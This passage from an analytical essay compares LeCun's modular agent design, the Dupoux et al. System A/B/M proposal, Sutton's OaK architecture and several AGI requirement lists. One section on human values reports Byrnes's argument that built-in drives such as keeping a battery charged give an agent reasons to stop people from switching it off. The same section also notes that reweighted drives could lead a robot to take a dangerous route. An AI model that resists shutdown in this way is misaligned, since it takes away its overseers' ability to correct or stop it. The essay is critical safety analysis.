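| Drive straight over the wet patch | 1 + 7 + 1 | 2 + 1 + 0 | 12 |
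| Go round the table | 2 + 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 0 | 9 |
| Wait by the tap | 0 + 0 + 0 | 5 + 5 + 5 | 15 |

The robot goes round the table. Without the critic, waiting would have a cost of zero, so the robot would wait and the water would never arrive. The 7 in the first row consists of 1 for energy and 6 for the danger of falling. If the world model failed to recognise the wet patch, the prediction would not include that danger, the total cost of the direct route would fall to 6, and the robot would take it.

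The actor can also improve a plan instead of picking one from a list. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which would let the system calculate how a small change to an action would change the total cost. It could then shift the route a little further from the table leg. This works less well for choices such as left or right, where LeCun expects the actor to need other search methods.

Uncertainty greatly increases the computation needed for planning. If the world model allows three possible outcomes at each of 10 steps, a single plan has 59,049 possible futures. LeCun proposes examining only some of them and choosing plans with a low average cost. A more cautious agent would also favor plans whose cost varies little.

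### Acting with and without a plan

LeCun calls this planning cycle Mode 2. In Mode 1, the actor uses a learned policy to get an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost module to choose it. Mode 1 is fast enough for catching a falling glass, while Mode 2 suits less familiar tasks, such as working in a new kitchen. He compares the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

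An agent can use planning to train its reactive policy. After the robot has planned its way round the table many times, it can train a policy to produce the same actions from the same states. It then needs only one pass through a network to choose each action. An agent can run several such policies at once, but it can plan only one complex task at a time because it has only one world model.

The configurator lets that single world model serve many tasks. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of finding something to drive in a nail. The configurator would set the perception module to look for heavy, solid objects, the actor to plan how to pick one up and swing it, and the cost module to check whether the object is near enough and easy to hold. LeCun argues that using one model saves hardware and lets tasks share knowledge, so what a robot learns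 about glass while washing up is also useful when it packs a box. He speculates that a brain large enough to hold many separate world models might not need a configurator, which implies that a general intelligence with enough resources might do without one.

Long tasks need several levels of planning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) uses the example of a cook making crêpes. A high-level plan contains steps such as mixing the ingredients. This step is a condition that the lower level satisfies by planning hand movements.

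LeCun leaves open how the configurator, which he calls the "most mysterious" module, would learn to find suitable intermediate steps. This gap is serious, since people had to supply these steps even when V-JEPA 2 moved a cup.

### A controller that decides when to learn

Engineers still decide what a language model learns from, in which order, and when to stop. In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues, including LeCun, proposed that the system make these decisions itself.

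System A learns from observation and builds the world model. System B learns from action, by trying things and seeing what happens. Each helps the other. System A gives System B compact descriptions of states, predictions to plan with, and a curiosity reward. System B finds better data for System A, for example by turning a box over to show its far side. (This division differs from Mode 1 and Mode 2. A and B are ways of learning, while the two modes are ways of choosing an action.)

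System M connects A and B to each other and to an episodic memory, which stores experiences for later replay. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to the part of a computer network that sets the routes without handling the traffic. It doesn't see images or send commands to motors. It receives a few summary signals and opens or closes the pathways between the other parts. In symbols it is a policy,

π(a^m | s^m)

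where the meta-state s^m is the set of internal signals and the meta-action a^m is a change of routing. A meta-action can also switch a part between using what it knows and learning something new. The signals come in three kinds:

| Kind of signal | Example | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, about the system's own knowledge | The world model keeps predicting badly | Let System B explore, and train System A on the results |
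| Species-specific, from a built-in detector | A person looks at the learner and points | Attend to that spot and learn strongly from what follows |
| Somatic, from the body | Tiredness | Cut off the senses and muscles, and train on replayed memories |

The detectors can be very simple. For example, human infants prefer faces because they prefer a dark T shape on a light background.

Dupoux and colleagues propose hardwiring System M, so that it stays the same throughout the agent's life while A and B learn. They argue mostly from biology. Animals are born with attention biases, critical periods and sleep, which organise learning before the animal knows anything. They admit that a fixed controller may seem extreme, because people also learn how to learn, at school for example. But they argue that a fixed System M can still support advanced kinds of learning. It can detect a teacher and route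 the lesson into A and B. It can also feed A and B memories in place of sensory input, let them simulate what might happen, and train them on the successes.

This shows that a system with a fixed controller could go to school. It's less clear that the controller would still control how the system learns afterwards. A student who finds out that testing herself works better than rereading has changed how she learns. That knowledge would have to be somewhere in A or B, so some of the control over learning would itself be learned.

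### Learning by watching someone else

Imitation is the paper's main example because it requires alternating between the two kinds of learning. Suppose a robot has to learn to open a jar by watching a person.

At first the robot plays with objects. System M sends its movements and their results to System A, which learns what the robot's body can do. A curiosity reward leads System B to try more of the movements that System A can't yet predict.

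When a person picks up a jar, a built-in detector responds to their face or hands. System M directs the robot's attention to the person and routes the video to System A and the episodic memory. The video doesn't include motor commands, so System A has to infer what the person is doing from how the scene changes.

The robot then has to translate the action to its own body, which has different joints and perhaps only two fingers. It can copy the result (the lid comes off) or the movement (one hand holds while the other twists). System A translates the action, and System B practises until the lid comes off. If practice stops helping, System M can switch the robot back to watching.

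No existing robot learns this way from start to finish. Developers usually avoid the translation problem by having people steer the robot by remote control. This records the right motor commands but takes a person's time for every new skill. According to Dupoux and colleagues, pretraining on videos of people reduces the need for remote control but doesn't eliminate it.

### Starting the system by imitating evolution

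None of the three systems can easily start first. System A needs informative data from B, B needs compact descriptions from A, and M needs trustworthy error signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues propose to solve this with two nested loops. A set of numbers φ plays the role of a genome and specifies the starting point:

A_0, B_0, M = Init(φ)

The inner loop is one lifetime, in which A and B learn from the environment Env under the control of the fixed M:

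A_(i+1), B_(i+1) = Update(M, A_i, B_i, Env)

The outer loop, evolution, searches for the φ that minimizes L, a score of how badly the agent did over its whole life. People design only L and the environments, and the search has to find everything else, including the rules for selecting data.

The outer loop requires an enormous amount of computation because each simulated life gives it only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points. If a life lasted one year and the simulator ran 1,000 times faster than reality, simulating a million lives would take 1,000 simulators a full year. Researchers have mostly studied such nested problems in fairly simple settings. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied, but they report no experiment.

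An engineer may not need the outer loop. The system must choose what to learn from and when, and ordinary software in a scaffold could do this by collecting each day's failures, deciding which are worth practising, and starting a training run overnight. Another AI agent could manage the training in place of the human engineers. Neither approach would need a hardwired module that evolved together with A and B, although either might learn less efficiently.

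### What is built in and what is learned

| | LeCun's design (2022) | Systems A, B and M (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed during the agent's life | The intrinsic cost | System M |
| Learned | Perception, world model, critic, policies | Systems A and B |
| Origin of the fixed part | A designer writes it | A search over simulated lives finds it |
| Least specified part | How the configurator learns to set subgoals | The full set of signals and routes in System M |
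| Learning during use | Possible for the world model, critic and policies | The main purpose of the design |

LeCun's design fixes the agent's objectives and leaves the control of its modules flexible, whereas Dupoux and colleagues fix the control of learning and allow rewards to come from a task or from the system's own curiosity. The designs could be combined, but the agent would then need both a configurator and a System M, and neither paper specifies how the two would divide the work.

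The two proposals also differ in how much they emphasize action. LeCun wants agents to learn as much as possible by observation, because trial and error in the real world is slow and dangerous, but he considers how much agents can learn by observation an open question. Dupoux and colleagues treat observation and action as equally fundamental.

In both designs the learned parts can keep changing after deployment, which brings back catastrophic forgetting. Neither paper offers a new solution to it. Dupoux and colleagues exaggerate when they write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", since a model can adapt to material in its context window and a scaffold can save notes. They mention several recent methods that adapt a model while it is running, but consider them minor variations on a rigid system.

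### Human values in the cost module

LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could make an agent safe as well as motivated. Along with hunger and pain, it could include enjoying human company and praise, and finding human pain unpleasant. He wants these drives to be unchangeable, whether by learning or from outside, so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. Nobody could then repair a badly written drive in a running agent, whereas Silver and Sutton rely on users to correct a bad reward.

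Even if the drives are fixed, the configurator can change their influence because it sets their weights. If it cut the weight on falling to a third, the cost of the robot's route over the wet patch would drop from 12 to 8, below that of the safe route. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make an agent's drives hard to control, including those that serve as safety guardrails, and he prefers to let the configurator change only the weights. That restriction would not prevent the kitchen robot from switching to the wet route, because the switch requires changing only one weight.

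Steven Byrnes, who researches the motivations of brain-like AI, makes the most detailed criticism. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) first argues that several of the proposed drives work against human control. An agent that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from charging. Removing hunger and pain from the list of drives wouldn't be enough, because an agent that badly wants to design a better solar cell also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

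Byrnes's second argument concerns the friendly drives. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. In his version, people rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, a network learns to reproduce the ratings, and the designer freezes that network inside the cost module. The network might then give a perfect score to a room full of people on a morphine drip who are thanking the machine that supplies it.

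The frozen network may be inaccurate on scenes unlike those it was trained on, and the critic may mispredict the future cost of an unfamiliar plan. Planning makes both errors more likely to matter, as it does with errors in the world model, because the actor tends to pick plans that the cost module scores too favourably.

One reader objected that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's representation of the scene, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the first error but would make the ratings harder to collect, because people would have to judge states they can't read. He also asked how a frozen cost module could work with representations that keep changing as the world model learns. For example, a number in the representation that rises when somebody is in pain might mean something else after another year of learning, but the cost module would still treat it as a sign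 of pain. Another reader suggested letting the world model change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all within five years, but that would give up much of the continual learning the design is supposed to provide.

LeCun responds to worries about control by arguing that people can give such an agent goals and guardrails, and that its structure forces it to follow them. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him telling Newsweek that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". NeuronFeed's *AMI Labs* describes a similar approach at his new company, where agents would plan their actions subject to safety guardrails.

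A guardrail can be stronger than a weighted cost. If the robot must reject any plan with a serious danger of falling, it rejects the wet route however low that route's total cost is. Because the planner has to check each plan before acting, people also have a clear place to add a rule, which is an advantage over a system whose goals are spread through its weights. But the check works only if the world model predicts the violation and the cost module recognises it. Compliance with a rule such as "stay half a metre away from people" is easy to measure. Nobody knows how to write an equally reliable test for manipulating people or for harming them in ways they don't notice, and Byrnes's argument is mainly about goals of that kind. If an agent can pursue only the goal it has been given, its safety depends on that goal being right. Byrnes thinks the problem can probably be solved, since people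 are sometimes kind, but he wants a solution before anyone builds the rest of the system.

Hardwiring System M raises a similar question, because a search finds its design, which people may not understand. Dupoux and colleagues warn that an agent driven by internal signals could develop something like addiction, and they suggest people may need to audit and constrain System M.

### The evidence, and what AMI Labs has shown

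Both papers rely heavily on comparisons with children and animals. LeCun's best-known example is the teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need far more practice. The example makes it plausible that prior knowledge of the world speeds up learning, but it doesn't show that this knowledge has to be in a separate world model or that a configurator has to manage it. LeCun finds a rough counterpart in the mammalian brain for each of his modules, but he says the design isn't specifically a model of the brain.

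The other evidence comes from parts that work alone or in small combinations. MuZero, a game-playing program, combines a learned world model with planning and plays at a superhuman level. Curiosity rewards have helped in video games but have been used little in robots so far. Other programs do parts of System M's job, such as replaying surprising experiences more often. In 2017, Hamrick and colleagues trained a controller that decided whether to simulate the future or react at once, based on the task's difficulty. That result supports having a controller but counts slightly against hardwiring it, because this controller learned when to switch.

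The case for the complete architecture is much weaker than the case for its parts, since the hardest problems may appear only when several modules learn at the same time. Dupoux and colleagues call their architecture a blueprint and a "conceptual sketch", and they think fully autonomous learning with a broad scope is probably decades away. They propose comparing the complete system with people, for example by counting the attempts it needs to learn a new video game or the hours of speech it needs to learn a language. Success on such tests would be far better evidence for the architecture than the analogy with children.

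LeCun now has a company to pursue his side of the programme. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) recounts that he told Meta in November 2025 he was leaving, and that he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. AMI Labs says on its website that it is building systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe, which is nearly a summary of the 2022 design.

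By late 2026 AMI had disclosed little about its progress. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has explored uses in manufacturing and biomedicine, and in software for doctors with the healthcare company Nabla. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even partners and suppliers of world-model companies sometimes don't know what their work is for, and describes the silence as a way to keep competitors from copying the companies.

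Such secrecy is normal for a young company and doesn't mean the design is failing. But it leaves outsiders to judge the design by published research, which mostly concerns the world model. Tech Times describes preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 as support for predicting representations, but also as evidence that current models remain brittle. A robot that completed a long household task after choosing its own intermediate steps would provide much more evidence about the 2022 proposal, because it would have to do the configurator's job.

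## Joining the parts: Sutton's design for learning from experience

LeCun's design does not specify how an agent would find the intermediate steps of a long task. Richard Sutton's OaK (Options and Knowledge) starts from that problem. An OaK agent is supposed to invent its own intermediate steps, practise them, learn what they lead to, and plan with them, for as long as it runs.

Notes on Sutton's 2025 talk by the blogger galtay list three aims. The design should contain nothing specific to a particular world. The agent should grow from what it experiences while running, without a special training phase. Only computing power should limit how sophisticated the agent becomes. A designer who accepts these aims can supply learning algorithms and a reward, but not a door detector or the subgoal "reach the door".

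### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed justify these aims with the big world hypothesis. According to Amii, a research institute in Alberta, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't represent the best policy or the exact value of every situation (the total reward it can expect from there on). It has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in.

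Suppose a delivery robot works in two buildings and can store only one number to predict how long the lift takes. The lift takes 20 seconds in one building and 60 in the other. If the number can't change during use, the best choice is 40, which gives a squared error of 400 on every ride. Now suppose the robot moves its estimate halfway to the true time after each ride, and makes 100 rides before changing buildings. After each change of buildings, the squared errors are 1,600, 400, 100 and so on, which average about 21 over the 100 rides. The lift times never change, so the robot has to keep learning only because it can't store both of them.

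*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of its environment, which limits the agent whatever its capacity. So although a robot with room for two numbers could stop learning, building a bigger agent does not remove this limit. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed argues more simply that if the two largest systems in the world are equally complex, neither can hold a complete model of the other.

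This is a convincing argument that no agent can know everything in advance. But it supports a functional requirement, to adapt during use, which the delivery robot could meet by writing the current lift time in a file. Sutton and Javed insist that the weights must change too. Javed's example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of how their body is positioned. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. A note to watch their feet would hardly replace those years of practice, so the example fits the view that notes work better for facts than for skills, but it doesn't show how much of this relearning a machine would need.

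### From a feature to a plan

An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Lecture slides from McGill University give the example of a robot that goes forward until it gets too close to an object. Sutton's abstract, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, describes a five-step cycle that produces options and puts them to use. For a robot that discovers doors, it might go like this:

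1. **Feature.** The robot's network keeps generating new units, most of them useless. One happens to respond to doorways. Nobody tells the robot what a door is, but the unit helps it predict reward, because its charger is often in the next room.
2. **Subtask.** The robot sets itself the problem of getting to a place where this unit is active.
3. **Option.** By trial and error, it learns a way to reach the doorway from anywhere in the room, and when to stop.
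4. **Model.** It learns what following the option leads to: where it ends up, how long that takes and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. **Planning.** It treats "go to the doorway" as a single action and compares it with the alternatives.

In the finished design, all five steps would run at the same time, and the robot would use what it learned in one round to build further features. A robot that can reach doors might next find a feature that distinguishes rooms, and then learn options for crossing a whole building.

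The subtask needs some care. If the robot cared only about reaching the doorway, it might learn to drive down a flight of stairs to get there. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the ordinary reward count all the way through the subtask and add a bonus at the end. Stopping in state s is worth

z(s) = v(s) + (w_high − w_now) · x(s)

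Here v(s) is the estimated value of state s for the robot's real task, and x(s) is how active the feature is in that state. The robot estimates values by giving each feature a weight. w_now is this feature's current weight, and w_high is one of the highest weights it has had.

Being in a doorway might be worth only 0.1 today, if the charger is in the same room. If being there was worth 1 when the charger was next door, the bonus is 0.9. The robot then practises reaching doorways for the days when it needs to. A feature whose weight never changes doesn't need a subtask, since the robot can learn its value once.

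### How an option shortens the search

To plan, the agent repeatedly updates its estimate V(s) of each state's value:

V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) · V(s′) ]

The maximum covers every option o, including single actions. Here r(s, o) is the expected reward while the option runs, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that it ends in s′, discounted by how long the option takes.

Suppose the robot is 30 steps in front of a door and the charger is 10 steps beyond the door. In each sweep, the planner updates every location from the values of the previous sweep. With four single-step actions, the charger's value spreads back one step per sweep and reaches the robot after 40 sweeps. If the robot also has the option of going to the door, the value reaches the door after 10 sweeps and every location in the robot's room on the eleventh. The planner compares five choices per location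 in each sweep instead of four, but the total falls from 160 comparisons per location to 55.

Learning the option and its model takes far more work than one such search. The robot benefits only if it plans often and the model stays accurate. If someone moves the charger to another corner of the next room, for example, the way to the door stays the same, and the robot only has to update the values.

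Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of 72 cells, divided into two rooms with one opening between them. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and each step on a patch of floor between the start and the opening cost 1 point. The agent first learned an option for reaching the opening, then wandered at random for 50,000 steps to learn models of the option and the single actions. (About 20,000 steps were enough for nearly optimal plans.)

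The reward-respecting option went round the patch, and planning with it was much faster than planning with single actions. An option that took the shortest path crossed the patch and made planning slower than having no option. The planner probably spent time considering a route that was rarely part of a good plan. An agent that invents its own options can therefore get worse at planning if it chooses the wrong subtasks.

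In a larger grid with four rooms, a third of all moves went in the wrong direction. Planning with reward-respecting options was again faster than planning with three other kinds of option. Planning with single actions eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value than planning with any of the four kinds of option, though Sutton and colleagues think the difference may not be significant.

These experiments run the last four steps of the cycle one after another. The researchers chose the openings as features, and each cell had its own input, so the agent didn't have to recognise an opening from a camera image. Sutton and colleagues left feature construction to future work, and they call the architecture that would include it "Oak".

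### Networks that stop learning

An agent can construct new features for years only if its network can keep learning, and standard networks gradually lose that ability. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration. They made a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned from 1,200 examples to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to a new pair.

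Early in the series, the networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, even though the tasks hadn't become harder. This differs from catastrophic forgetting because the networks were failing at the *new* task, not at old ones.

Loss of plasticity can happen even when the environment stays the same. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm also used on language models. It improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, although the floor and the ant's body had not changed. Many units in the network had become inactive.

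Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the ordinary way but occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It keeps a score u for each unit:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ |w_out|

where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. When the algorithm replaces a unit, it gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. The new unit then has a grace period in which to become useful. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one replacement every 200 updates.

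On the ImageNet tasks, continual backpropagation performed best of the methods tested. In a second test, a network learned 100 classes of images, adding five at a time while still training on the earlier ones. By the end, a standard network was 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, while continual backpropagation avoided the loss completely. It also kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps, but only when combined with a small penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

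Dohare and colleagues conclude that only methods that keep adding random variation can preserve plasticity indefinitely, but their own results are less clear-cut. On the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. In a test with handwritten digits, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, though the largest still lost some. Dohare and colleagues say that an equally systematic study of large language models would have been too expensive. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary training breaks down over long sequences of tasks in fairly small networks, but it is uncertain how soon this would happen in a model with a trillion weights.

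### A step size for every weight

Continual backpropagation helps a network learn new things but does little to protect what it already knows. OaK relies on learned step sizes for that. In the simplest case, training corrects each weight by

w_i ← w_i + α_i · δ · x_i

where δ is the prediction error, x_i is the input to that weight, and α_i is the step size. Ordinary gradient descent uses the same α for every weight. OaK learns a separate one for each, so that weights holding settled knowledge barely move while others adapt quickly.

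Sutton's 1992 IDBD algorithm raises a weight's step size when successive corrections go in the same direction and lowers it when they go in opposite directions. Suppose the delivery robot now predicts the lift's arrival from two inputs, the number of people waiting and the brightness of a flickering lamp. If the robot underestimates the effect of the queue, most corrections to the queue's weight are upward, so its step size grows. Corrections to the lamp's weight go up and down at random, so its step size shrinks and the robot stops learning from the flicker. In effect, the algorithm uses each new ride to test whether the previous corrections helped, the idea behind what Sutton calls "online cross-validation".

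Popular training algorithms such as Adam also adapt the step size for each weight, but they do so by normalising the size of recent gradients. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* that this ignores how the adaptation affects the error the learner is trying to reduce, which matters because an input can vary a lot without being useful.

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. Oak Lab's first research post presents NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in noisy data in tests, while ordinary gradient descent learned the noise as well.

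Sutton says in the podcast that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with learned step sizes and a method of generating new units. These experiments don't establish that. Dohare and colleagues kept training the network on old classes when they added new ones, and ignoring noise is a different skill from retaining old knowledge while learning something that conflicts with it. A convincing test would train a large network on a single stream of experience for months and check how much of its earlier ability it retained. This would be expensive because Javed doesn't think developers can add these algorithms to an existing model, so the network would have to learn its step sizes along with everything else from the beginning.

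### What is still missing

Sutton acknowledges that nobody has built a complete OaK agent, but he thinks he has "a vision and inklings" of how to do every step, and that the whole is within reach. The Alberta Plan, which he published with colleagues in 2022, divides the work into 12 steps. Sutton hopes to achieve step two, reliable continual deep learning, in the next couple of years. The second half of the plan is about finding abstractions, so by his own account most of the work lies ahead.

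Feature discovery looks like the harder problem. A large network has far too many units to give each one a subtask. In the grid experiments, the model of each option was a table with one row and one column for every feature. With 10,000 features, each table would contain 100 million numbers, and the tables for all 10,000 options would contain a trillion. More compact models would help, but the agent would still have to choose which features to create options for.

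Sutton and colleagues propose to judge features partly by how useful they are in planning. But the agent doesn't know whether an option helps until it has learned both the option and its model. It can learn about many options from the same experience, as the grid agent did while wandering at random, but it still needs computing power and memory for each candidate.

Sutton replies that designers couldn't choose the right abstractions anyway, because the right ones depend on the world the agent lives in. Javed points to elite athletes, who often have private names for very specific movements that no outsider would have thought of. This is a good reason to want an agent that finds its own abstractions, but it isn't yet a method for finding them.

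Oak Lab also aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, though general intelligence doesn't require this. Javed concedes that just storing that many parameters would probably take more power with current technology. Sutton estimates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, what takes 2,000 watts today would take 20 watts in ten years. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab expects to save energy partly by having the agent learn from each moment without storing or replaying data. That would be an advantage for a robot, but it also rules out rehearsing old experiences, one of the simpler protections against forgetting.

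### The head start from human text

A language model is trained on much of what people have written, so an OaK agent that had to rediscover medicine or accounting by trial and error would be at an enormous disadvantage. The podcast's hosts pressed Sutton and Javed on this, pointing out that schools pass on 10,000 years of knowledge much faster than anyone could learn it from experience.

Sutton answers that prior knowledge and learning aren't opposed in principle, but that in practice researchers attached to human knowledge tend to neglect learning. He expects people to copy trained agents, so few agents would have to start from scratch. Javed adds that an agent's experience would include exposure to human culture. At an MIT lecture reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton accepted that designers can build in domain knowledge, but argued that the agent must also become more complex while it runs.

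These replies make the aim of building in nothing about the world much less strict than it sounds. It limits what goes into the design but not what a particular agent may know when first deployed. Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they want, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. On that reading, a language model that learned reliably during use would address much of Sutton's complaint. Javed sees the programming tool Cursor as a small step in this direction because its developers update some of its models with data from many users, but he objects that one user still can't teach the model something specific.

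Sutton and Javed are more critical of synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. To generate useful training data, experts would first have to work out how the drone should fly, whereas the drone could learn from its own echoes. Sutton adds that any program for generating data describes a tiny world compared with the real one.

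When a host mentioned that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His argument about who should maintain the simulator is reasonable, but in making it he accepts that simulated experience is useful. The need for human engineers may also shrink as AI systems take over more of their work.

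Some of Sutton's claims about present systems go too far. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued in June 2026 that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. This is wrong at least for mathematics, since AI systems settled a series of open problems in complexity theory a few months later. In the podcast, Sutton treats mathematics and board games as special cases because their rules are known in advance. He then says that no system learns a model of its world and plans with it, but MuZero and V-JEPA 2 both do. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is much easier to defend.

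### Where Sutton and LeCun disagree

| | OaK | LeCun's 2022 design |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | Learning rules and the five-step cycle | Six modules, including a fixed set of drives |
| Main source of knowledge | The agent's own actions and their results | Observation as far as possible, then action |
| What the agent pursues | Reward from its environment | Low cost, as computed by its own cost module |
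| What the world model predicts | Where an option ends and the reward on the way | The representation of the states that follow |
| Source of subgoals | Features the agent constructs | The configurator, by a method LeCun leaves open |

A cost is just a negative reward, so the difference between the two matters mostly at the start of learning. A robot with a built-in cost for falling can avoid its first fall if its world model predicts it. An OaK robot has to learn from experience that falls reduce its reward, unless it is a copy of a robot that has already learned this.

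They disagree more about passive data, and the evidence favours LeCun. V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from video and then needed very little robot data to plan simple movements. In the grid experiments, the agent could learn about an option while behaving differently, but only because it knew which action it had taken at each step and how likely the option was to choose that action, and ordinary video doesn't include that information. An OaK agent could still use video to find features, but it would need experience with known actions to turn those features into options.

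OaK's advantage is in planning over long periods. To predict the result of a 30-step walk to a door, a model that predicts one step at a time has to feed its own predictions back in 29 times, and its errors can accumulate. An option's model predicts the result of the whole walk at once. LeCun also wants predictions over longer periods, at the higher levels of his planning hierarchy, but Sutton is more specific about how an agent could learn to make them.

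But the models in the grid experiments predict only the average outcome. If an option ends at the left door half the time and at the right door the other half, the predicted state is halfway between the two. Sutton and colleagues point out that this does no harm if the agent estimates value as a weighted sum of features, because the average value of the possible states then equals the value of the average state. With a more complicated estimate, the planner could give a high value to a state that never occurs.

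The two approaches could be combined. An encoder trained on video could supply candidate features, and OaK's cycle could turn some of them into options. If an agent had already learned "hold the cup" as an option, along with a model of its outcome, it could find that intermediate step itself, whereas people had to supply it for V-JEPA 2.

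## Checking present systems against lists of requirements

The closest thing to a general agent that can be tested today is a language model in a scaffold, since neither LeCun nor Sutton has a complete agent. Three recent papers list requirements to check it against. The lists are based on different kinds of evidence, and the same agent can do well on one and badly on another.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

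*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper's list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and analysing which scores rise and fall together. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, hearing, speed and three kinds of memory, and each counts for 10% of the total score.

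GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but only 4 out of 10 for working memory, because it handled text well but sounds and images badly. It also got 4 out of 10 for retrieving what it knew, with no points for avoiding invented facts. Like GPT-4, it got zero for storing new long-term memories.

The questions about long-term storage ask an assistant to do ordinary things, such as repeat a grocery list or recall a film from last weekend. An assistant that saves notes could easily repeat the list. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and document searches as "capability contortions", in which a strength covers up a weakness. They object that these workarounds take a lot of computation and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated context, and they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Although their questions test a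 functional requirement, their commentary favours a particular component. A grader therefore has to decide whether saved notes count as part of the system before interpreting the score.

The total is also hard to interpret. A system that scored zero on memory storage and perfectly on everything else would total 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would be severely impaired. For the same reason, Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* to giving every ability equal weight. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses geometric means, which multiply the scores together so that strengths can't make up for a gap. GPT-5's four working-memory scores were 100%, 0%, 25% and 50%. Their ordinary average is 43.8%, but their geometric mean is 1.9%, apparently calculated with a tiny number in place of the zero.

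This goes too far in the other direction because it treats every ability as necessary. A well-educated adult who was born deaf would lose most of the points for hearing but is plainly a general intelligence. A gap in memory storage is more serious because it can stop a system from learning a new job. No formula for combining scores can show which gaps matter in this way.

### Five pillars that a system must contain

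The list in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* comes from cognitive science and from research on complex adaptive systems, which organise themselves through adaptation and feedback. Subasioglu and Subasioglu give assessment criteria for five of their six components:

- fusion of the senses in an embodied system
- core directives, or built-in drives
- knowledge structures that the system creates and revises
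- many closely connected expert modules
- an orchestration layer that coordinates them

Subasioglu and Subasioglu have no independent measure for the sixth component, interconnectedness, which is supposed to emerge from the other five. They rank systems on a five-level scale by how the systems implement those five pillars, and leave open whether even the top level is sufficient for True Intelligence.

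An assessor applies this list by looking inside the system, for example to check whether it has one shared representation for all its senses. An agent without built-in drives falls short on the requirement for core directives however well it performs, so the list can't show whether a system has reached human-level ability.

### Bakshi's 23 constraints

Bakshi draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and takes some ideas from speculative fiction but doesn't count it as evidence. From 30 proposed requirements, Bakshi kept 23 that were supposed to be necessary for any general intelligence, independent of one another, specific to one level of description, and supported by at least two fields of research. They range from causal reasoning and curiosity to taking part in institutions and reasoning about other agents' incentives. Bakshi analyzes six in detail and describes the other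 17 as candidates.

Some items don't clearly pass Bakshi's own test of necessity. Bakshi leaves open whether a general intelligence needs intrinsic curiosity, a continuous identity, or knowledge that builds up in layers. Another item, a persistent world model, is a component requirement because Bakshi specifies that new evidence must change the model's weights. Saved notes, which Bakshi describes as routine in deployed agents, don't count.

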